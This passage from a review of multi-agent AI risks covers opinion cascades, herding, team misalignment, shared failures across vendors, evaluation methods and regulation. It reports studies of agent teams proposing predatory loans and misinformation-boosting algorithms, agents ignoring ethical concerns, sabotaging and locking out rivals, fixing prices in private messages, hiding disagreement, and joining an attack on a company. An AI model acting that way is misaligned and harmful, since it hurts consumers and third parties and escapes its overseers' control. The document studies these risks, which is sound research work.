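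*h* = *u* − artanh(*u*)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As *u* increases from 0 to 1, the right-hand side rises to a maximum and then falls. If *h* is above that maximum, no value of *u* solves the equation and a wrong consensus can't last. The slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 1/[β(1 − *u*²)], which is zero when *u* = √(1 − 1/β). The threshold is therefore

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

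For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so *h*_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. An agent at this threshold would pick A 74% of the time in an evenly divided group. If β is 1 or less, conformity is too weak to sustain a wrong consensus.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the threshold by starting groups with 95% support for the opinion that the model disfavoured. The threshold correctly separated the opinion pairs where groups stayed with the disfavoured opinion from those where they recovered. More than 60% of the pairs were below the threshold for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

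One such pair for Gemma was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided always settled on the first. Groups that started with 70% support for the second could settle on either, and nearly all groups that started with 90% support for it kept it.

A temporary push can have the same effect as a starting majority. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents. On the gender question, the group switched to the stubborn agents' side and stayed there after the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, where Gemma's leaning is above the threshold, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 stubborn agents. By the same equations, with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, about 15 stubborn agents would permanently change the opinion of a group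 of 50. In some of De Marzo and colleagues' cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

### What "aligned" means in these simulations

De Marzo and colleagues count a group as aligned if it holds the opinion it would reach if its members started evenly split. That opinion is only the model's default. Nobody had decided in advance which opinion was right, and between cats and dogs there is no right answer. A group that leaves its default may be just as good by human standards, or even better.

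The setting also encourages conformity. The agents have no memory, don't see their own previous opinion and give no reasons. The other agents' opinions are almost the only information in the prompt, so following them may be a sensible response to a vague question. The researchers imposed the starting majority and turned off or minimised the models' reasoning. When they reworded the prompt in five ways, the formula still fitted, but some opinion pairs could move across the threshold.

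Shifts may be less permanent when agents have memories. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), agents met in pairs and remembered their last five encounters. After the stubborn agents left, the group's average behaviour moved back toward its old level. The experiment used one small model and mostly groups of 12, so it doesn't show which result is more typical.

Agents also conform less when a question has a correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 models by showing them a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer only 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned first. However, some models follow a group even on settled facts. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) found that groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents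 moved toward the model's own view on whether the Earth is flat, while groups of Gemini agents averaged the views they were given.

### Popularity without a starting majority

A majority can also form by chance. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment in which people had chosen among unfamiliar songs. Agents based on 13 models each in turn picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could see each song's recommendation count, which started at zero.

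Groups of agents with the same model and the same songs ended up with different hits, because early recommendations attracted more recommendations. Two equally good posts on a social media feed became unequally popular in the same way. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the recommendations differed from the agents' independent choices by about four times as much, on average, as in the human experiment.

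The human groups also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, people's later choices were closer than their earlier ones to what they liked independently. The models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is inexact because the people listened to different songs and the agents only read lyrics.

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, especially those that reason before answering. But De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models generally conformed more than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning may explain the difference. De Marzo and colleagues had largely switched it off, and it halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' tests.

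A developer could reduce this kind of herding by changing a single model. Both β and *h* describe how one agent responds to a list of opinions, so a tester can measure them by showing one agent an invented list. But the list has to resemble the real setting. Yang found that a model's response to several agents at once predicted its groups' behavior fairly well, while its response to one other agent predicted it poorly. Lowering β as far as possible would be a mistake, because an agent that ignores everyone can't learn from agents that know more.

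### Why group size matters

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied groups in which no agent could see the overall majority. Agents met in pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. Across four models and 11 pairs of words, the groups nearly always eventually agreed on one word.

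The winning word was often not the one that agents preferred at the start. A single Llama agent with no memories preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more the preference reversed. For "her" and "his", agents based on all four models started with almost the same tendencies, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

A group can reverse its members' preference. In an invented example, new agents choose word A 55% of the time. After a mismatch, the agent that chose A switches to B 60% of the time, while the agent that chose B switches to A only 30% of the time. A therefore loses an average of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 users per mismatch, and B gradually takes over.

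In a small group, a few lucky matches can establish A before this happens, but in a large group luck averages out and the same word wins every time. Flint and colleagues found that the group size needed for this consistency varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents could therefore be misleading about how a system with thousands would behave.

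Here too, "misalignment" means only a departure from what single agents prefer, and the prompt explicitly rewarded agreement. The outcome also follows from how a single model behaves. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's word probabilities for each one and used them to simulate groups of any size. Testing an agent with no memories covers only one of the 1,365 cases.

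### Teams that split up a task

The clearest evidence that well-behaved agents can form a worse-behaved group comes from teams given tasks to complete. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams based on the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal, with specialist agents emailing one another. The researchers based these ten tasks on US federal agencies' enforcement actions against companies.

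In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents split the work and approved each other's code. One team had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which fake news was more popular than real news. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

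A language model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

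In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study, a single agent recognized that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory and suggested financial health programs instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

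Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the gap. Without the refusals, the gap narrowed from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues identified two likely causes from the transcripts. One is that the task is divided. An agent that only prepares a financial projection may see nothing wrong with its part, whereas an agent working alone has to consider the whole proposal. Any ethical constraint that the manager leaves out of the instructions does not reach the other agents. In the news task, single agents mostly added fixed safeguards against misinformation, while teams almost never did.

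The other possible cause is that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. The transcripts can't prove that these were the causes, but adding reviews alone didn't close the gap.

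A newer model did much better on some tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. The study found no clear overall gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, two OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble formatting emails correctly when sending them.

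Improving the single model can therefore remove most of the gap, but the gap remained in the news task, and tests of single agents would not have revealed it. The researchers also chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often teams would misbehave in ordinary work.

### Facts that only one member knows

A team can also reach a worse decision than one agent when its members have different information. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Clara and David. All four know the same three points in Clara's favour, and each also knows a different point in David's favour. Each agent therefore knows more points for Clara, but together they know four for David and three for Clara.

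Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind, each with one clearly better option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. For most Claude models, groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time.

An agent may not share what it knows, or may share it without changing the others' minds. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gives evidence of agents hiding their disagreement. In its experiments, agents with assigned private beliefs talked in groups where 80% privately disagreed with the view that seemed popular. Agents often went along with that view even without instructions to fit in. When asked privately afterwards, they gave estimates of how many others disagreed that were 14 to 38 percentage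 points too low.

One agent that gives the right answer may not stop others from following a wrong majority. In classic experiments with people, a single correct dissenter made others much less likely to conform. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments with AI models, a correct dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference when the models answered without reasoning.

### Agents that share a market or a computer

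Some of Anthropic's experiments gave agents separate goals instead of a common task. In the overloaded job queue, for example, each agent was only trying to get its own work done. The similarity that led many agents to choose the same branch name sometimes hurt the agents themselves. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, all the agents adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

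Similar behaviour can also weaken competition. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, with each agent trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

Equal prices alone don't prove that buyers lost out, because sellers in a competitive market may also charge the same price. The harm depends on how far prices stay above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report for the version without messages. Training agents to refuse secret agreements could prevent price-fixing that relies on them, but it would do less when each seller only responds to public information.

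Newer models were better at resolving conflicts. Anthropic told three agents to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents began to sabotage their rivals, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or were never settled.

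Mythos 5 also coped better with an unreliable source. When one of four agents reporting on road conditions lied more and more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In a separate test with up to 80 agents building a game, only Sonnet 5 both worked closely on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Older models either abandoned many of their changes or avoided working on the same files.

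Greater ability doesn't automatically bring these gains. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before ending the conflict, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner. The conflict began because the agents had incompatible instructions, so a test with only one agent would never create it. An agent could have prevented it by stopping to ask a human about the instructions.

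In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson considers it likely that the agents were already misbehaving to some degree before they made contact, and that the group made this worse. The incident may therefore not be an example of agents that behave well alone but cause harm together.

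## Tests that measure many systems together

Testing agents one at a time can't reveal a conflict that starts only when three of them share a codebase. Evaluators have to measure several systems together to find such effects. They can do this before release, with tables of joint outcomes and simulations, or afterwards, with field experiments and monitoring.

### Tables of joint outcomes

A failure matrix, which Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, introduced in 2023, has a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. A row of ones is a systemic failure, meaning that every available system fails the same person. Here is an invented example:

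| Person | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jon | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Max | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nora | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system fails two of the six people, so testing any one system alone would show an error rate of 33%. If the errors were independent, all three systems would fail the same person 3.7% of the time, but here they all fail one person in six, Ida. If the developer of system A corrects one of its two errors, its error rate falls to 17% whichever error that is. But if the correction helps Jon, for whom the other two systems already worked, all three systems still fail Ida.

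Toups and colleagues applied this method to the recorded outputs of nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The records covered 11 datasets and the years 2020 to 2022. On every dataset, the three systems for that task all failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows one dataset for each task.

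| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On many of the datasets, all three systems failed on about half of the items that the most accurate one got wrong. When the most accurate system failed someone, there was therefore only about an even chance that either of the others would work.

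Improvements to single systems did little to change this. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points. Its system corrected 78 errors on texts that all three systems had misjudged, but it also made 78 new errors on texts that the other two already misjudged, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Across all the cases where a system improved, systemic failures made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only about 10% of its improvement. This is not surprising, since items that every system gets wrong are probably harder. Still, a falling error rate can be a poor guide to whether the worst-served people are better off.

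The matrix can also reveal group differences that separate accuracy scores miss. Toups and colleagues examined how three models and two dermatologists had judged 656 images of skin conditions. On images of darker skin, the models were all right or all wrong together more often than the baseline predicts. On lighter skin, this happened slightly less often than predicted, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). The dermatologists' judgements showed no such difference, although overall they coincided more than the models' did.

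A failure matrix requires an agreed right answer for every item. It also describes a single moment, so it can't detect a feedback loop. The rows in the commercial audit were test items rather than customers, so the researchers could count shared failures but not the people harmed by them. Toups told Stanford HAI that the researchers didn't know where companies used these systems or who the users were.

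### How much agreement is too much

Toups and colleagues deliberately made no allowance for some items being harder than others, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for people. Jo shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model's accuracy is 50%, so a baseline that considers only accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on

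0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

of questions. If their errors are independent within each group of questions, the true figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. An analyst who ignores difficulty would find 32 points of excess agreement between two models that have no influence on each other and no special flaw in common.

Jo tested this on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used to study shared wrong answers. Jo used item response theory, a method from school and aptitude testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and predicts each result from the two. Once the baseline included difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

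That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo analysed OpenAI's models alone, they showed almost no excess correlation, but it grew as Jo added other companies' models to the sample. The same thing happened with 40 random forests (a type of statistical model) that Jo trained to predict people's incomes. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect where they are most widespread. Tieman and Markou's correction for tempting wrong answers has the same weakness, because it uses other language models to determine which answers are tempting.

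Jo also proves that for any pattern of results, some baseline is complex enough to make the models look independent, so analysts can't just pick the baseline that fits best. Jo recommends that they use theory to decide what the baseline may explain away, test a varied set of models and questions, and report whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo concludes that some of the excess agreement there is real. For HELM, which has a less varied set of models, the question remains open.

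The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator doesn't need one to count the people no system serves, but the baseline matters when choosing a remedy. Buying from more vendors may help if the vendors share a flaw, but it won't if an item is hard for every possible system.

### Simulated populations

Joint-outcome tables treat each result as separate, so they can't show how one agent's behaviour affects another's. To study these effects, Pierucci and colleagues propose reproducing the harmful pattern in a simulation. Researchers choose a risk, such as collusion, and write down the local rules they think produce it. They then run a population of agents under those rules to see whether the pattern appears, and test remedies in the same simulation. Finally, they compare the results with data from real deployments.

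Their example is a news feed of 48 items that AI agents browse and endorse. The researchers reshuffled the items for every visit and varied whether agents could see how many likes each item had. Agents chose almost exclusively from the first few positions. Visible likes mattered only among those top items, and a large number of likes had no more effect than a small one. In such a feed, hiding the like counts would do little to stop someone who controls the ranking from steering what the agents endorse. A test that showed an agent one item at a time would have missed the effect of position.

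Pierucci and colleagues require an explanation to reproduce the pattern and to identify the process responsible, with evidence from real cases that this process is at work. They report no comparison between their own experiment and a deployed feed.

Researchers can simulate a system of AI agents with the same models and tools that a company will deploy. Simulating people is harder, because language models only stand in for them. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) tested how well language models imitate people. The study ran a 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods on a real forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit.

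The simulated forum had about the right number of users and new posts, and it covered nearly the same topics as the real forum. However, it had too many comments, its threads were too long, and its average toxicity was too high. Simulated opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic. A company that used this simulation to decide whether to moderate posts or comments could easily make the wrong choice.

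Other researchers check individual behaviour. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated users' comments with what the real users wrote, instead of asking raters whether the comments seem plausible. Even a simulation that closely matches past behaviour may not respond correctly to a change, such as a new ranking rule. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) therefore checks whether its agents reproduce known results of experiments with people before using them to make new predictions. By this standard, a simulation of X should reproduce Gauthier and colleagues' finding that turning ranking on changed opinions but turning it off did not.

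Details that seem trivial can also greatly affect the result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They wrote each agent's character description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the content the same. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another leading model's rate by 1 point.

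Ye and colleagues recommend that the amount of checking depend on the claim, with modest checks for a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis and the most for one that guides policy. Simulated crowds may be too uniform. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a recent review found that most studies measuring how much simulated people's behaviour varies reported less variation than among real people. Such agents could herd more easily than humans, which would make the simulation exaggerate the risk.

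### Experiments on whole communities

Companies can avoid the problem of imitation by experimenting on real users. Usually they give some users a new algorithm, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two groups. This works only if neither group affects the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, examined a common failure in which both algorithms learn from the same data, so each benefits from what the other's users do.

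Suppose people on a video platform watch 10 minutes of newly published videos a day. A new algorithm shows these videos more often, which adds 10 minutes. It also learns which new videos are good as people watch, which adds as much as 10 more. If the whole platform switched to the new algorithm, people would watch 30 minutes. The old algorithm would gain as much as 8 minutes if it had the same information.

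If the company randomly gives half of its users the new algorithm, only half of the data comes from people using it. Those users watch 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 minutes. The others watch 10 + 4 = 14 minutes, because their algorithm also learns from the first group. The measured difference is 11 minutes, although the full effect is 20.

The company could instead randomly assign each country the new or the old algorithm. Suppose 80% of the data an algorithm uses to infer a user's tastes comes from people in the same country, and the other 20% is split equally between countries with the new algorithm and countries with the old one. In countries with the new algorithm, 90% of the data would then come from people using the new algorithm, compared with 10% in the other countries.

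| Design | Minutes with new algorithm | Minutes with old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform uses one algorithm | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Half of users switch | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Half of countries switch | 29 | 10.8 | 18.2 |

This design is called cluster randomization. It still misses a little of the effect because some data crosses borders. Brennan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found signs of this leakage in a real experiment on a large recommender system. In a quarter of the test, which was divided by country, the new algorithm promoted recent content. Engagement with recent content also rose in countries that kept the old algorithm but whose users watched much the same content as users in the treated countries. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison from one experiment, so it isn't conclusive.

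Another solution is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. But both algorithms then have less data to learn from, and if one needs more than the other, the comparison is biased in a new way. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) also notes that complete separation removes the shared loop but has drawbacks.

Randomizing communities makes an experiment less precise, because people in the same community resemble one another. The formula for panels of models applies here too. If 1,000 users in one country have an average correlation of 0.01, they provide about as much information as 91 independent users (1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.01)). An experiment with 20,000 users in 20 countries is about as precise as one with 1,820 unrelated users.

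Even cluster randomization misses effects that reach every community at once, such as those of machine-written pages entering the training data of models used worldwide. Most experiments are also too short to show whether an encyclopedia loses its editors over ten years.

### Monitoring after release

Slow or worldwide effects are visible only once systems are in use. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for some of these effects. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission enforces the rules for these services, while national authorities supervise smaller ones (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

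Each of the largest services has to assess the systemic risks from its design and algorithms, take measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The risks named in the Act include illegal content and harm to minors, elections, fundamental rights and media pluralism. Media pluralism is a property of the whole news supply rather than of any single answer, so a test of whether a chatbot cites its sources correctly would not measure it.

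The Act also lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or check whether its countermeasures are adequate, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was one of the first to use these rules when it asked Google for data on how the AI Overviews in its search results affect traffic to other websites. In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to examine the same feature after a complaint from newspaper publishers, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026).

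The Act now also applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people chat with it without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Act covers the chat function. They argue that it could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment.

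Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that companies make the first assessment of their own risks under the Act, and that it is not yet clear whether the rules have improved matters. The 2026 assessments and audits are now being published, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call such documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication built a searchable library so that researchers can compare companies and years.

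Separate assessments can also miss a combined effect. Suppose a newspaper loses 9% of its visitors to one company's AI summaries, 7% to a chatbot and 6% to a third service. Each company could truthfully call its own effect modest, but the newspaper has lost 22% of its visitors in total and may have to close.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the harm from ten ordinary models that reject the same applicants might not qualify.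 Coverage under the Digital Services Act depends on the size of a service's audience, so it could include harm from a simple model that many people use, but not from a hiring vendor with a few hundred corporate clients.

### Where current tests stop

AI companies report many of their own tests in system cards, documents published with new models. Some of these tests involve more than one copy of a model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described open-ended conversations between two copies. In 2026, the company ran experiments in which groups of agents shared markets, job queues and codebases. But a company that tests only its own models can't find out how often its models and a competitor's fail the same people.

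In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that current evaluations also stop too early within a single product. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a mental health chatbot provided by their company. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service classifies this ordinary stress as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report.

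A test of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model's reply suited the information it received. A test of the finished product might reveal the unnecessary report but not which component caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how information changes as it passes between components. This is difficult because different companies often run the components, and each company usually sees only its own. AI agents make it harder because they may choose different tools each time.

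The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often such chains cause harm. Tracing would also cover only one product at a time. An auditor who followed every step in the example would know why one employee's case escalated, but would need a joint-outcome table to find out whether a hundred other employers used the same crisis classifier.

### Who could run these tests

Outsiders can already run some of these tests. Anyone who can pay to use several commercial models can ask them the same questions and build a failure matrix, and researchers can use the same access to simulate groups of agents. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's X feeds without the company's help. But outsiders can't randomize whole countries or see how many people depend on a system, so they need companies to share data or run experiments.

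Companies have reasons not to test for shared failures. Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the commercial audit and the hiring study, told Stanford HAI that vendors may not realize they all fail the same people. A company that did find out would learn little about how it ranks against competitors, and publishing the result could expose it to lawsuits. Creel expects no improvement unless policy encourages monitoring all the systems together.

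A regulator or other trusted body could do part of this without seeing anyone's model. It could send the same test cases to every vendor in a market, and each vendor would return only its system's decisions. The body would compare these with the correct answers, which it keeps secret, and fill in the failure matrix. It would have to change the cases regularly so that vendors couldn't train on them. The cases could be invented, so that no applicant's or patient's data would leave a company.

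Such a test would show which kinds of people all the systems fail, but not how many real people this affects. Counting them requires linking different companies' records about the same person. That takes legal authority and strong privacy protection, because the linked file would reveal where each person had applied for jobs, loans or treatment. The Digital Services Act's rules on data access are a partial model. Vetted researchers could request comparable data from several large services and estimate the services' combined effects, for example on newspapers' traffic. The Act gives them no such right to data from companies it does not designate, including most vendors of hiring software.

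## Training goals and rules that take the wider system into account

Once evaluators can measure a joint effect, developers can try to train models to avoid it. That means changing the alignment target, which is whatever developers train or instruct a model to serve. Most targets, such as carrying out a user's intentions or answering honestly, concern one user at a time. Several proposals would extend them to cover people outside the conversation or the combined output of many models.

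### Telling a model how many people it talks to

The simplest proposal is to have a model's written principles address its wider effects, as one passage in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) does. Because Claude "is talking with a large number of people at once", nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking, and avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

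OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on the individual user. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, GPT can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). GPT can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

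A chatbot can give every user a balanced answer and still limit the range of arguments the public hears. Suppose there are ten good arguments about a proposed tax, five on each side. If a chatbot gives everyone the same two arguments from each side, its answers are balanced, but a million users hear only four arguments. A chatbot that picks two from each side at random for each user is just as balanced, and all ten arguments reach the public. A test that scores one answer at a time would rate the two equally.

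There is little evidence about whether such text works. Anthropic writes that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but also that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions that the company measures political bias, but an unbiased model can still give many users the same answers. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in the passage on scale, then comparing the range of answers they give to many users.

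The main difficulty is that Claude sees only the conversation it is in, so it can't tell whether a million other users have read the same arguments. It could still follow a policy that doesn't require this knowledge, such as choosing arguments at random. Anthropic has "visibility into patterns across many interactions" and can use them to write more specific guidelines. In one week's sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. If Claude influences politics, it probably does so more through the facts and arguments it selects than through voting advice.

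### Rewarding answers that differ

In 2025, Tianjian Li and colleagues introduced Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which builds variety into the training reward instead of relying on the model's interpretation of a text. The model writes several answers to each request. A scorer rates the quality of each answer, and a trained classifier groups answers that mean essentially the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by a measure of how much it differs from the others.

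In a simplified version of the wedding toast example, raters give sentimental toasts a quality score of 0.8 and funny ones 0.7, so all toasts become sentimental if only these scores count. If the reward is instead the score multiplied by the share of other toasts that are of a different kind, the result depends on the mix. When 90% of the toasts are sentimental, a sentimental one earns 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and a funny one earns 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so training favours funny toasts. The two rewards are equal when 53% of the toasts are sentimental. A toast of gibberish would earn nothing, however unusual, because its quality score is zero.

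In this example, variety lowers the average rating from 0.8 to about 0.75. But in Li and colleagues' tests on five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, models trained with DARLING produced answers that were both better and more varied than those of models trained on quality alone. In competition mathematics, DARLING raised the chance of a correct answer both on a single try and over several tries. The researchers attribute these gains to the model exploring more approaches during training when variety is rewarded. If this also holds in commercial chatbots, companies may be able to increase variety without lowering ratings.

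A more serious objection is that the classifier only checks whether answers differ, not whether they represent anything people value. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI serve people with differing values and perspectives, tries to define what the variety should represent. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of people prefer sentimental toasts and 40% prefer funny ones, a distributionally pluralistic model would write sentimental toasts 60% of the time, not 53%.

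A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population do, which makes no sense for questions of fact. If 10% of people believed that the Earth was flat, the model would say so a tenth of the time. Developers can avoid this by matching the population only on questions with no single right answer, but they then have to decide which questions those are.

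### Training models to make different mistakes

Some decisions have a right answer, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Here the aim is to keep several lenders from making the same mistake about the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that rarely all fail the same person.

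In their setting, *k* lenders each use a model that predicts yes or no. Each model must be accurate on its own, and a joint failure occurs when all *k* are wrong about the same person. Let *q* be the probability that one training run produces a model that is wrong about her. As with the ten advisers, copies of one model are all wrong about her with probability *q*, and models trained on independent datasets are all wrong about her with probability *q*ᵏ.

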